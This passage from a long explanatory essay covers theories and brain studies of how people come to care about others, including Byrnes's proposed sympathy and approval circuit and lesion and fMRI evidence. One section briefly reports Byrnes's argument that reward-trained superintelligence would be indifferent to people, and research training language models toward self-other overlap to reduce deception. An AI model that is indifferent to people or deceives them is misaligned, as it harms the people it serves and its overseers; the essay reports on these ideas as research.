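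#### When other people's welfare pays

A reader of Byrnes's essay suggested that the correction might never come if the environment is right. Young humans can't look after themselves, so for years their own welfare depends on how other people are doing. In the example, if Ahmed always shared enough of his lunch to give me a reward of 0.5, there would be no prediction error and his meal would keep its value. The prediction would be correct, and this is the kind of learning that Zhang and Hackel produced with cartoon characters.

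Byrnes answered that people drop childhood habits as soon as their situation changes. Byrnes had good reason not to drive as a child, but started without hesitation on reaching the legal age. Bedtimes, hobbies and a home address changed just as easily. A child benefits from having healthy, happy parents until the child earns a living, and teenagers are notorious for not caring about their parents' welfare even while they still depend on it. Byrnes also doubted that a child's concern for parents would generalise to other people, having called two people "mom and dad" without ever extending this to everybody else.

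The reader replied that adults needn't be stuck with an old expectation, because being nice to people is still rewarded in almost every setting and adults are right to keep expecting that. Byrnes took this to mean that kindness is entirely self-interest, and strongly disagreed. Byrnes thought old habits can survive when an adult still finds them appealing or has never thought of an alternative. For example, someone might stay religious until they move to a city and make atheist friends. But the lack of an alternative can't explain why adults stay kind, Byrnes argued, because everyone has thought of being selfish.

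The driving comparison is weaker than it looks, because a child may come to like seeing her father happy, but a child who obeys a rule against driving hasn't come to like not driving. Byrnes also allows for exceptions in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, such as childhood phobias, which sometimes last into adulthood, and regional accents, which certainly do. Even so, the reader's version has trouble explaining why people help when they can get nothing in return. Most participants in the shock experiments gave up money or effort for a stranger they had no reason to expect anything from, and a brain as good at telling situations apart as Byrnes describes should have detected that nothing would come back.

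#### Simulating people in order to predict them

Other people are among the hardest things to predict, and the best model we have of a human brain is our own. If I predict what Ahmed will do by running his situation through my own brain, I may end up with some of his feelings. *Why Does Empathy Have an Off-Switch?* suggests that our ancestors evolved circuits for predicting one another and later used them to model themselves. The brain would then register a prediction that a companion will be happy in the same place as a prediction about itself, and act on it unless something marked it as belonging to someone else. The essay calls this speculation and raises a difficulty. On this account, sharing a feeling depends on working out what someone thinks, yet sharing a feeling seems to be automatic, while working out what someone thinks seems to take a decision.

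This version has an advantage over Millidge's, because a simulation that helps me predict another person is worth keeping whether or not it brings me a reward such as food. Byrnes agrees that people simulate each other by default, but disputes that this makes them care about each other. For example, remembering how you picked up tofu with a fork can help you pick up feta, but it won't make you like feta more.

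Simulation can also produce the opposite of sympathy. One reader described coming from behind in a strategy game, imagining the opponent's dismay and chuckling. Byrnes gives the example of Alice, who steals a kettle and burns her fingers on it. The kettle's owner is pleased precisely because Alice is in pain. In both cases the person accurately imagines what someone else feels, and something other than the simulation determines whether they welcome it. And if simulating a suffering person is unpleasant, the easiest remedy may be to think about something else.

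### Simulated agents and future AI

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) tested something similar with simulated agents that learned by reward to keep their own energy up. One agent had all the food and could eat it or pass it to a partner. When it could only see how hungry the partner was, it hardly ever shared. When the researchers also added half of the partner's need to its own, it passed food mainly when the partner's energy was low. This is not quite a fair test of Millidge's argument, because the partner's energy arrived as a separate input and the agents had no particular reason to represent it the way they represented their own.

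Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, came closer. Each of their agents learned to predict its own reward, then used the same predictor to estimate the others' rewards from what they were doing. These estimates were good enough for the agents to learn to cooperate in three games, for example by cleaning a river so that apples would grow for everyone. But the predictor learned only from the agent's own experience, so it was never corrected when another agent got an apple and the observer got nothing. The researchers also added a separate term that made the agents care about the estimates. They therefore built in both of the things that Byrnes says a brain doesn't get automatically. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) likewise sets the weight on others' welfare in advance, and concedes that its model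 can't show where such a weight comes from.

Millidge and Byrnes both wrote with AI in mind. Millidge thinks that an AI with a learned predictor of reward might develop some empathy for humans if it represents their situations much as it represents its own. Training on human writing makes this more likely, though lacking a human body makes it less likely, and any such empathy would only be a starting point for further training. Byrnes is much more pessimistic in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, written in early 2026. Byrnes argues that an artificial superintelligence that learns from reward as the brain does would by default be indifferent to people, unless its designers built in something like human social instincts, and that nobody yet knows how to do that. Byrnes exempts the language models of the time, arguing that they get their abilities mostly from imitating humans, but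 one reader objected that reward was taking up a growing share of their training. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) train language models to represent themselves and others more alike, rather than relying on the overlap to appear by itself. They hope this will make the models less deceptive.

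## A proposed inborn circuit for sympathy and the wish for approval

If spillover from our own rewards fades within minutes, as Byrnes argues against Millidge, something else has to keep people caring about each other. Byrnes proposed a candidate in 2024 in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, developed it in 2025 and revised it in May 2026. It is an inborn circuit, somewhere in the hypothalamus or brainstem, that produces a positive reward signal when a friend seems happy and a negative one when a friend seems unhappy. Byrnes thinks this circuit, which nobody has found yet, also makes people want to be liked.

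Such a circuit has to respond to the letter about a father's death as well as to a sobbing face, but genes cannot connect it directly to the meaning of the words. Byrnes's solution has four steps.

### From noticing a person to reading a feeling

The process starts when an animal detects a member of its own species, or *conspecific*. Nearly all animals behave differently towards conspecifics than towards anything else, for example by mating with them, fighting them or raising them. Byrnes infers from this that animals have inborn detectors for the sight, sound, smell or touch of a conspecific. In people, a face or a voice might trigger one. Each detector sets off what Byrnes calls the *social attention reflex*, a fast, involuntary response, rather like a startle, that turns the person's thoughts to whoever is there.

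Learning then extends the reflex to people who are absent. Part of the brain learns which thoughts tend to accompany the reflex, and eventually its prediction alone can set off the reflex. Similarly, someone who hears that there is a big spider behind them gets nervous before seeing it. When the reader of the letter thinks about her friend, the reflex occurs even though the friend is miles away.

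Next, the reflex withdraws your attention from your own body. When you attend to how you feel, your thoughts about feelings have to fit what your body is doing, so it is hard to think "I'm calm" while noticing your heart pound. Byrnes suggests that the reflex breaks this connection for a fraction of a second. Whatever else is on your mind, which at that moment is another person, can then activate your concepts of feelings by association.

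Finally, the inborn circuit treats the resulting signal as the other person's feeling. Suppose Nina frowns at her phone while a colleague watches. He has learned from his own life that frowning goes with displeasure, so her frown weakly activates his concept of displeasure, though he feels fine. A predictor that has learned to connect this concept with his own displeasure then responds as usual. Because the reflex is active, the circuit registers that somebody else seems displeased. The circuit needs no inborn information about Nina, phones, or even frowns. News of a death can activate the concept of grief in the same way.

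The colleague could have learned what a frown means through the kinds of experience Heyes describes. Millidge's argument begins with the overlap between "I am displeased" and "Nina is displeased", and Byrnes adds a mechanism that tracks whose feeling it is.

This process involves much less than empathy in the everyday sense. The colleague doesn't have to imagine being Nina, and the circuit responds only to what she seems to feel, not to what she sees or believes. The hypothalamus and brainstem already have their own signals for pain, pleasure and bodily arousal, but the circuit could not use the information that she is looking at a saxophone.

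One reader suggested a simpler design in which inborn circuits respond directly to facial expressions. Byrnes doubts that this is the main route, because blind people seem to have normal social instincts. There is some evidence for a more direct route in monkeys, though. Yu, Katz and Krauzlis (2026), in *Neuronal processing of facial expressions in the primate superior colliculus*, found two largely separate groups of neurons in a visual area of the midbrain, one responding more to threatening faces and the other to fearful ones. These responses may or may not be inborn. If they are, the brain could have both routes, but only the one through learned concepts would work when someone reads a letter.

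### Why learning has to pause

The predictor that responds to Nina's displeasure first learned by comparing its output with the colleague's own state. If it kept learning while he watched her, it would soon stop responding to her.

Suppose that the concept of pain makes a child's brain predict pain at a strength of 1, and that the learning rate is 0.3. The child sees five other children fall over but is not hurt. Each time, the child's own pain is 0, so the prediction is wrong and the learning rule reduces it by 30%.

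| Falls seen | Prediction if learning continues | Prediction if learning pauses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 1.00 |

By the fifth fall, the response to other children's pain is almost gone. The child would also get worse at predicting its own pain, because the predictor works from the concept of pain without any information about whose pain it is. Byrnes therefore proposes that the predictor learns only while a person is attending to their own body. At other times the brain still uses its output but doesn't correct it. Similarly, a reader absorbed in a novel about a furious hero may feel little or no anger. Without the same pause in learning, the reader's concept of rage would gradually lose its connection with real anger.

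The thought "she is in pain" also has a learned value, which could fade separately. The value of Ahmed's lunch faded because no reward followed when he ate. In Byrnes's proposal, the inborn circuit responds to the thought with a reward signal. This matches the brain's expectation, so there is no error to make the value fade. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of someone who realises an hour after a confusing remark that it was a compliment. The pleasure comes at that moment, prompted only by a thought.

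If thinking about a suffering friend is unpleasant, people should learn to think about something else. Byrnes agrees that they often do. They stop seeing a friend who is always miserable, or burn out in jobs with traumatised people. He finds it more puzzling that anyone keeps paying attention. He suggests that people do so partly because they want to be seen as compassionate, because anxiety drags their attention back, and because they have separate drives such as love. People also can't simply decide to believe that a friend is fine, because the brain forms beliefs by predicting what will happen, not by choosing the most pleasant option.

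### Friends, enemies and how much is at stake

A signal that somebody seems displeased doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to help. Byrnes adds a *friend-or-enemy* setting, which is positive for people who seem to be on your side and negative for those who don't. A friend's pleasure is rewarding and a friend's pain is unpleasant, while the reverse is true for an enemy.

The strength of the response depends on *arousal*, a brief jump in bodily alertness when you notice or think of someone. Byrnes uses it to measure how much seems to be at stake. You may feel friendly towards both your neighbour and your boss but react more strongly when your boss looks annoyed.

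Byrnes draws the circuit as a diagram. The following notation is not his, but it expresses the same idea:

reward = arousal × friend-or-enemy × perceived pleasure

Arousal runs from 0 to 1, and the other two from −1 to +1. Here is what the rule gives when four different people seem to be in severe pain:

| Person in pain | Arousal | Friend or enemy | Perceived pleasure | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
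| Friend | 0.5 | +0.8 | −1 | −0.4 |
| Enemy | 0.5 | −0.8 | −1 | +0.4 |
| Boss you mildly like | 1 | +0.4 | −1 | −0.4 |
| Stranger who is neither | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The boss's pain is as unpleasant as the friend's, because twice the arousal makes up for half the friendliness. Multiplying arousal by friendliness is only an approximation, since Byrnes thinks very high arousal is unpleasant in itself, as when someone feels overwhelmed.

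The theory doesn't easily explain the last row. Most people in the shock experiments gave up money or effort to protect a stranger, so either the setting starts somewhat above zero for a harmless stranger or they acted from another motive, such as a moral principle. Byrnes doesn't specify a starting value.

He also says he is unsure what changes the setting. One likely influence is whether a person is associated with good things, such as food when you are hungry. If the gains in the cartoon experiments led participants to see the character as a teammate, the inborn circuit may have made the character's happiness rewarding. On this view, reward learning determines whom we care about, but the caring doesn't depend on further gains. A daughter could keep wanting her father to be happy long after his good moods stopped benefiting her, as long as he still felt like a friend.

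A reader of *Social drives 1* raised cases that don't seem to fit, such as admiring a rival, pitying a wounded enemy soldier or envying a friend who wins an award. Byrnes answered that the setting can flip between friend and enemy within a second or two, depending on which aspect of a person you are thinking about. Genghis Khan may feel like an enemy when you think of the people he killed and like a friend when you think of his talent as a leader. Byrnes doesn't regard envy as a social instinct. If Sally has juice and you can't have any, watching her drink reminds you of what you are missing, much as eating your usual lunch would if the shops had run out of juice.

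These answers are plausible, but they make the theory harder to refute. If the setting can change whenever attention moves, almost any mixture of feelings about a person fits the theory.

### Four kinds of reward from one circuit

Byrnes sorts the circuit's rewards by whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about you.

| | The other person is not thinking about you | The other person is thinking about you |
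|---|---|---|
| Friend | *Sympathy Reward*: you want them to be happy and not to suffer | *Approval Reward*: you want them to feel good about you |
| Enemy | *Schadenfreude Reward*: you want them to suffer | *Provocation Reward*: you want to pick a fight with them |

"Sympathy Reward" and "Approval Reward" are names for groups of situations in which a single circuit is active. No part of the circuit detects whether somebody is thinking about you. Approval Reward comes from the timing of the social attention reflex.

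The reflex is especially strong when someone looks you in the eye, turns to face you or says your name. At such moments that person is usually thinking about you, so the feeling your brain picks up tends to be about you. Suppose a boy tells a joke and his aunt turns to him and laughs. Her pleasure produces a reward signal in his brain, which strengthens the thoughts he was having just before it, including the thought of her being pleased with him. After many such moments he wants her to like him, though his genes never specified being liked as a goal.

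The rule also predicts whose approval people will want most. Byrnes now thinks this depends on how much seems to be at stake with someone, though he used to think we want to be liked by the people we admire. He describes his nine-year-old, who longed to impress his parents but hardly cared that a four-year-old idolised him.

Byrnes thinks the same circuit can produce strong sympathy in one person and a strong wish for approval in another, because people differ in what sets off the reflex. Someone who barely reacts to a person across the room but reacts strongly to eye contact will get most of her rewards while others are thinking about her, so she will learn to want approval more than other people's happiness. Many autistic people may show the opposite pattern, because they find eye contact overwhelming and avoid it. Byrnes bases this mainly on everyday observation and hasn't tested it.

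The two rewards can also conflict. Sympathy Reward depends on how someone seems to feel, not on what they want, so by itself it would give you some reason to slip a perfect antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink against his wishes. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward would usually stop you, because your friend would be furious if he found out and the thought of his anger is unpleasant.

### Pride in being kind

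Approval Reward gives people a second reason to help, since most people are pleased with those who help them. It can also lead people to hide bad news or take credit for others' work.

Because a thought can set off the circuit, imagining approval brings a faint version of the reward that comes from receiving it. Byrnes thinks that pride often consists of this, and that people may imagine approval thousands of times a day without noticing. A woman whose friends admire compassion may feel proud while she visits a sick neighbour, even if none of them is there. But approval supports kindness only where people admire kindness, and among friends who admired ruthlessness she might take pride in being ruthless.

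Byrnes uses pride to explain why people often feel better after relieving someone's suffering than they did before they knew about it. In the numerical example, ending a friend's pain only raises the reward from −0.4 to 0. Byrnes attributes the rest of the improvement to approval, but sympathy alone could be a simpler explanation, because a friend whose pain has just stopped is often delighted, which makes the perceived pleasure positive.

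Private guilt is harder to explain, because people can feel guilty about things they are sure nobody will discover. Byrnes compares this to feeling uneasy while sitting on a sealed box that contains a giant spider, even though you know it can't get out. Similarly, a secret wrong produces some of the discomfort of earlier wrongs that came to light, because it resembles them. This explanation works for a single lapse, but over many years we would expect extinction to weaken the discomfort in someone who is never caught, unless something else maintains it.

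### How the punishment of norm-breakers could start

Approval Reward explains fairly easily why people follow norms. If your friends admire honesty, being honest pleases them, and their approval is rewarding to you. Byrnes adds that people mainly adopt the norms of those who seem important to them, as when thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds.

Byrnes also claimed that the wish for approval explains why people punish those who break norms. A reader objected that scolding a liar wins approval only if onlookers already understand that people who scold liars value honesty. In a group where nobody had ever punished anyone, there would be no examples to learn this from, so nobody would have a reason to start. Sympathy for victims might explain the first punishments for harmful acts, but people also punish harmless ones, such as wearing the wrong clothes.

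Byrnes replied with an account in two steps. In the first, punishment arises for reasons unrelated to approval. Suppose Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will buy only one. By arguing for sushi, Beth makes Alice's evening worse, so Alice's friend-or-enemy setting for Beth moves towards enemy. Alice gets angry, and hurting Beth becomes appealing to her.

Everyone sees quarrels like this and learns that people get angry at those who do things they dislike, so anger can show others what a person values. Suppose Carol admires Doris, who loves baggy jeans. When Carol mocks Ella for wearing skinny jeans, Doris concludes that Carol shares her taste. Carol enjoys the approval she expects from Doris, and so a harmless preference becomes a norm that people enforce.

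The reader found this plausible, as long as Byrnes can explain how the friend-or-enemy setting changes. He admits that he hasn't worked out how Beth's opposition would make her an enemy, so for now the reply relies on one of the least developed parts of the theory.

### What is established and what is conjecture

Byrnes is confident about the inborn detectors and the predictors that extend them to absent people. He is fairly confident about the withdrawal of attention and the reading of feelings, but considers the particular circuit for sympathy and spite speculative and oversimplified at best.

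The general framework has reasonable support. Small groups of neurons in the mouse hypothalamus control parental care, the need for company, and aggression. According to *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression*, silencing one small area stops male mice from attacking each other, while activating it makes them attack females and even inanimate objects. An essay in the magazine Asterisk, by a researcher sympathetic to Byrnes, adds evidence from songbirds. A young bird's dopamine neurons respond when a note comes closer to the tutor's song that the bird remembers, so a reward signal can depend on a comparison made inside the brain. When the bird sings to a mate, the same system suppresses its error signals. Social situations can therefore reduce learning, at least in birds, though this is very different from pausing it for a fraction of a second while a person thinks about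 somebody's feelings.

The evidence for inborn detectors of people is more mixed than Byrnes's confidence suggests. *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus* (Yu, Katz and colleagues, 2023) found that neurons in the same midbrain area of monkeys responded more strongly to faces within 50 milliseconds, earlier than the face regions of the cortex. Their activity distinguished faces from other objects with about 80% accuracy. But the response almost vanished when the researchers inactivated the main relay from the eye to the cortex, so it seems to depend on early visual cortex, which Byrnes counts as part of the brain's learning system. *Express detection of visual objects by primate superior colliculus neurons* (Bogadhi and Hafed, 2023) found that neurons there responded more strongly to pictures of real-life objects in general than to scrambled versions with matching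 visual properties. Faces may also attract attention less automatically than the theory assumes, since *Attentional capture by real and illusory faces* reports a failure to replicate that effect.

Being looked at seems to raise arousal, as Approval Reward requires. *Affective Eye Contact* describes studies in which people's bodies responded more to a live person who looked at them than to one who looked away. A face on a screen had no such effect. According to the review, this suggests that people respond to another's attention, not just to the sight of eyes. If so, a simple inborn eye detector can't fully explain the response, and learning must contribute.

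The most direct challenge concerns attention to one's own body. Hazem, Beaurenaut and colleagues (2018), in *Social Contact Enhances Bodily Self-Awareness*, played 28 people their own first name, someone else's name or white noise, and then showed them an emotional picture. They rated how strongly their bodies had reacted, and the researchers compared these ratings with changes in how well their skin conducted electricity, a measure of arousal. The average correlation was 0.17 after their own name, about zero after another name and slightly negative after noise. In a second experiment with 25 people, touch from a person had a similar effect, but touch from a brush did not. *How does the developing mind construct a self?* also reports that people count their heartbeats more accurately when they see a face looking at them.

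Names, touch and eye contact are among the events that should set off the social attention reflex most strongly. If the reflex withdraws attention from the body, we might expect people to judge their bodily reactions less accurately afterwards, not more. Byrnes could reply that the withdrawal lasts a fraction of a second and that these tasks take several seconds, long enough for attention to return. That would make the results compatible with the theory, but they don't support it, and nobody has yet observed the brief withdrawal.

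The neurons for the social attention reflex and the friend-or-enemy setting are also unidentified. Byrnes first guessed that the reflex was in the middle of the hypothalamus, but now thinks the sides are slightly more likely. He lists several regions of the cortex where the predictor that reads feelings might be, but says he doesn't really know.

### Experiments that could test the circuit

Byrnes expects little from psychological experiments, because he could explain almost any result. For example, if people with stage fright looked at their audience's eyes more than others do, he could say eye contact causes the fright, and if they looked less, he could say they were avoiding it. One reader complained that the model seemed to gain new parts as the discussion went on, and Byrnes acknowledged the danger of inventing explanations after the fact. Experiments on neurons could be more decisive.

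Byrnes suggests starting with neurons that detect another member of the same species, tracing where their fibres go and studying each destination in turn. A promising group of neurons would fire briefly when a mouse saw, heard or smelled another mouse, and also when the mouse had learned to expect one. While they fired, the cortex should respond less to bodily signals and learning should pause. Ordinary brain scans of people would probably miss such a brief event, because they track changes in blood flow over seconds.

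Byrnes expects the friend-or-enemy setting to depend on two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, like those for hunger and fullness. *Estrogen Receptor Alpha–Expressing Neurons in Bed Nucleus of the Stria Terminalis* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes connections in both directions between the mouse brain areas for aggression and for mating, but such connections don't show that the areas inhibit each other or that they affect sympathy. A stronger test would use the levers from Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues' experiment. If researchers switched a rat's setting from friend to enemy, the rat should go from avoiding the lever that shocks its neighbour to pressing it more. Byrnes knows of no evidence that rats go out of their way to hurt a rival, apart from ordinary threats and attacks, so the circuit in rodents may produce only sympathy.

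Researchers could test the pause in learning by recording from neurons that respond both to an animal's own pain and to the pain of others, like those in the rat's anterior cingulate cortex. An unharmed rat would repeatedly watch its cagemate receive shocks. If the neurons' response to the cagemate faded as quickly as an ordinary extinguished prediction, that would be evidence against the central mechanism, at least in rats. If the response lasted, researchers could try to keep learning switched on while the rat watched, which should make the response fade.

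The effects of disabling a single brain region are harder to interpret. Rats with a silenced anterior cingulate cortex kept pressing the lever that hurt their neighbour. This would fit Byrnes's circuit if the region supplies it with information about others' feelings, but it fits simple emotional contagion just as well. The two explanations predict different responses to a rival's pain. If the region does supply Byrnes's circuit, silencing it should also remove any reward a rat gets from that pain. Contagion alone would make the pain unpleasant, so there would be no reward to remove.

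## What brain studies show about valuing other people's welfare

Nobody has yet found Byrnes's circuit in a human brain, but studies of people can test what all the reward-based accounts of concern predict. If reward signals lead people to care about each other, another person's gains and losses should affect some of the same brain regions as one's own. Damage to those regions should also change how people treat each other.

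### From an active region to a feeling

Most of the human evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow. Blood flow rises a few seconds after neurons in an area become more active. Researchers might scan people while they watch a stranger win money and again while nobody wins, then map where the signal differs. Each point on the map averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons.

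Inferring a mental state from such a map, which neuroscientists call *reverse inference*, is unreliable when the active region also responds to other things. For example, researchers might conclude that a woman enjoyed giving to charity because a region that responds to pleasant things became active when she gave. Suppose that region is active in 80% of the situations people enjoy and in 40% of those they don't. If people enjoy half of all situations, seeing the activity raises the chance that she enjoyed giving from 50% to only 67%. If they enjoy one in five, the chance rises from 20% to 33%.

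We can't tell from activity in the anterior insula alone whether someone is pleased or upset. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, its activity tracked how bad women felt about other people's pain, but it also tends to become active when people receive a reward. Activity in the nucleus accumbens may mean that a person wants something rather than likes it, since rats can want food more without enjoying it more.

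### When somebody else wins

*Vicarious reward* is a reward response to something good happening to someone else. *Common and distinct neural correlates of personal and vicarious reward* (Morelli, Sacchet and Zaki, 2015) pooled 25 fMRI studies of vicarious reward, in which 575 participants saw or imagined another person getting something good, such as money, praise or a pleasant taste. It compared the results with those of 42 studies in which 805 people received rewards themselves.

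People's own rewards and other people's rewards both activated the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. The nucleus accumbens responded more strongly to people's own rewards. Other people's rewards produced more activity in regions that help us work out what someone is thinking, perhaps because you need to know what someone likes before you can be pleased that they got it.

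Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tends to follow how much a person values something, whatever it is. Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013) reviewed 206 fMRI studies of such signals in *The valuation system* and describe valuation as a step in which the brain places different options on a common scale. If other people's rewards are on that scale too, a man can weigh his sister's holiday against a new coat for himself.

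But two separate groups of neurons in the same small area, one for my rewards and one for yours, would look like an overlap on a scan. The result therefore doesn't settle the dispute between Millidge and Byrnes about how finely the brain distinguishes self from other. Morelli and colleagues also left out studies in which participants disliked, envied or competed with the person who won, so the overlap may not extend to these cases.

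The accumbens response to another person's gain seems to depend on how close that person is. *Win for your kin* reports that mothers' accumbens responses were similar whether they won money for themselves, their friends or their adolescent children. Earlier studies had found no such response to the gains of more distant people. The mothers also said they enjoyed winning for their children more than for their friends. Their accumbens activity didn't show this difference, which is another reason not to treat it as a measure of enjoyment.

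### Taxes, gifts and a food bank

Economists distinguish two reasons giving might be satisfying. People may be glad that the needy have more, whoever paid (*pure altruism*), or they may get satisfaction from their own act of giving (*warm glow*). Harbaugh, Mayr and Burghart (2007), in *Neural Responses to Taxation and Voluntary Giving Reveal Motives for Charitable Donations*, tried to separate the two by scanning 19 women who had each received $100. The women saw a series of transfers involving their own account and that of a local food bank. Half were mandatory, like a tax, and the women could accept or reject the rest. The researchers told the women that nobody would know their decisions, and later carried out one randomly chosen transfer of each kind.

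In a brain-imaging study of 19 women, activity in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, rose when a woman gained money and also when a food bank did, even if she had no choice about the transfer. Ten of the women responded more strongly to the food bank's gains than to their own. When they could choose whether to give their own money to the food bank, these ten gave 58% of the time, compared with 31% for the other nine. Activity in the ventral striatum and the women's ratings of their satisfaction were both higher when transfers were voluntary than when they were mandatory. This remained true after the researchers accounted for the money the women saved by refusing some transfers.

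The mandatory transfers are more informative than the voluntary ones because a woman who merely watches money arrive at a food bank has done nothing to be proud of. Byrnes's Approval Reward therefore doesn't easily explain her response, though it could explain the warm glow of giving voluntarily. Harbaugh and colleagues conclude that even taxation can produce satisfaction. The women's own satisfaction ratings also rose with the amount the food bank received, so this conclusion doesn't depend only on reverse inference from the scans. Splitting 19 people into groups of ten and nine gives only a rough idea of how well brain activity predicts generosity.

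### Learning which choice helps someone else

Watching a food bank receive money requires no learning. To test whether people can learn from others' rewards as they do from their own, researchers use the following game.

The participant first meets a second player without finding out who it is. They stand on either side of a door, wearing gloves, and wave in silence. The second player is really a researcher. Researchers tell the participant that the other player won't know about any extra money, so the participant can't expect thanks. The participant then chooses between two unfamiliar symbols. One wins points 75% of the time and the other only 25%, but the participant has to discover which is which. After 16 choices, a new pair of symbols appears. In some rounds the points turn into money for the participant, in others into money for the other player, and in the rest they are worth nothing.

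Researchers then fit the one-line learning rule to each person's choices, with a separate learning rate for each recipient. The lower the rate, the longer the person takes to settle on the better symbol.

*Ageing is associated with disrupted reinforcement learning* (2021) reports on 152 adults who played the game. Those aged 18 to 36 learned faster for themselves than for someone else. Compared with this younger group, those aged 60 to 80 learned more slowly for themselves but just as well for others. People who described themselves as more callous tended to learn more slowly for others.

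When people played the game in a scanner, activity in the *subgenual anterior cingulate cortex*, a small area within the ventromedial region, followed reward prediction errors when they were learning for someone else, but not when they were learning for themselves or for nobody. People who scored higher on empathy learned faster for others, and their activity in this area was more specific to learning for others.

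People's preference for themselves may depend on what is at stake. When the stakes were painful shocks instead of money, people were especially good at learning to protect someone else. This fits the earlier shock experiments, in which most people gave up more money to spare a stranger than to spare themselves.

Participants may learn to win money for another person because they like getting the answer right, not because they care about that person. The rounds in which nobody wins money are meant to control for this. In a 2025 study of brain damage, the 124 healthy adults who played the game were no more accurate when a stranger benefited than when nobody did, although they learned slightly more from each success when it benefited the stranger. The game also pays only one person at a time, whereas many real choices affect ourselves and others at once, as Rhoads, Gan and colleagues (2025)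 point out in *Neurocomputational basis of learning when choices simultaneously affect both oneself and others*.

### When the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is damaged

Researchers can't tell from a scan whether the ventromedial prefrontal cortex contributes to helping or is merely active at the same time. To find out, they need to study people with damage to that region. Such people are rare, and most earlier studies included fewer than ten.

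*Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* (Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues, 2024) compared 25 people with damage to this region, mostly from bleeding around the brain, with 15 people who had damage elsewhere in the brain and 40 with none. In each trial, participants could rest for one credit or squeeze a hand grip at 30% to 70% of their full strength for two to ten credits. Half the trials earned money for the participant and half for an anonymous stranger.

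The patients with ventromedial damage earned about as much for themselves as either comparison group did, but about a quarter less for the stranger. They chose to work for the stranger less often, and when they did, they failed to squeeze hard enough 13% of the time, compared with 5% when they worked for themselves. Healthy people failed 2% or 3% of the time in both cases. Weak hands or general apathy can't explain this pattern, since either would also have reduced what the patients earned for themselves.

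The researchers described the choices with a rule in which effort reduces the value of a reward:

value = reward − K × effort²

K measures how much effort puts a person off, and each participant has one K for working for themselves and another for working for the stranger. In all three groups, K was higher when working for the stranger. This K was about 2.2 times as high in patients with ventromedial damage as in patients with damage elsewhere, but the two groups had almost the same K when working for themselves.

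To see what this means, suppose the hardest squeeze counts as an effort of 6 and earns the stranger 8 credits. With a K of 0.1, the squeeze is worth 8 − 3.6 = 4.4, which beats the single credit for resting. With a K of 0.22 it is worth only about 0.1, so the person rests. (These values of K are invented, but the ratio between them is the one in the study.)

The location of the damage also mattered. Patients with damage near the midline, including the subgenual area, were less willing to work for the stranger and more willing to work for themselves. Damage further to the side had roughly the opposite effect, but only when these patients were compared with others who had ventromedial damage. The study had too few patients to map these effects precisely. The word "necessary" in the paper's title is a little strong, because the patients still earned the stranger about three-quarters as much as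 other people did.

#### Learning after the damage

In the 2025 study, Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues (*Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others*) gave the symbol game to 28 people with ventromedial damage, 21 with damage elsewhere and the 124 healthy adults. The patients with ventromedial damage picked the better symbol 57% of the time when playing for the other person, which was not reliably better than guessing. They did better when the points were worth nothing. This shows that they could still learn which symbol won more often.

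Their learning rates may explain their errors. They learned less from a good result when it benefited the other person than when it benefited nobody, and more from a disappointing result for the other person than from one for themselves. If someone learns three times as much from a loss as from a win, the better symbol's value will settle at around 0.5 instead of 0.75, and the worse symbol's at around 0.1 instead of 0.25. The gap between them shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4, which makes it harder to choose correctly.

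Damage to the subgenual area in particular was associated with poorer learning from the other person's good results. Earlier scans had identified nearly the same area, which makes it more likely that the activity in those scans contributes to learning. People usually do better when playing for themselves than for nobody, but the patients with ventromedial damage did not, so their problem with learning was not limited to playing for other people.

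Poor learning can't explain the results of the hand-grip experiment, because the screen showed the effort and reward for every offer, leaving nothing to learn. The patients must also have given the stranger's reward less weight or found effort for the stranger more burdensome. Basile and colleagues separated learning from helping in monkeys, in an experiment discussed by Lockwood, O'Nell and Apps (2020) in *Anterior cingulate cortex*. Monkeys without an anterior cingulate cortex could not learn which actions benefited another monkey, but they continued the helpful actions they had learned before the operation.

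The patients in Gueguen's study reported as much empathy on a questionnaire as everyone else. They may not have noticed any change in themselves, or they may still have felt for other people but been less moved to act. The two human studies come from the same research group and may well share many patients, so they are weaker evidence than two independent studies would be.

### The amygdala and the distance between people

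People are usually more generous to those they feel close to. Psychologists call this *social discounting* and measure it by asking people to place others on a scale from 1, the person closest to them, to 100, a random stranger. A common formula for what another person's gain is worth to you is

value = amount ÷ (1 + k × distance)

A larger k means concern falls off faster. The table shows the value of $100 going to three different people, for two invented values of k.

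| Who gets the $100 | Distance | k = 0.02 | k = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest friend | 1 | $98 | $94 |
| Acquaintance | 20 | $71 | $45 |
| Stranger | 100 | $33 | $14 |

The two people in the table treat their closest friends almost alike, but one values a stranger's gain more than twice as much as the other does.

Kalenscher, Lüpken and colleagues (2025), in *Steeper social discounting after human basolateral amygdala damage*, studied five people with Urbach-Wiethe disease, a very rare genetic condition that had damaged the basolateral part of the amygdala on both sides of their brains. All five were women from South Africa, according to Scientific American's *How a Tiny Brain Region Guides Generosity*. They and 16 healthy women decided how to share money with people at different social distances from them. The women with amygdala damage gave less overall, and their generosity fell more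 steeply as social distance increased. Differences in empathy, personality or number of friends didn't account for this.

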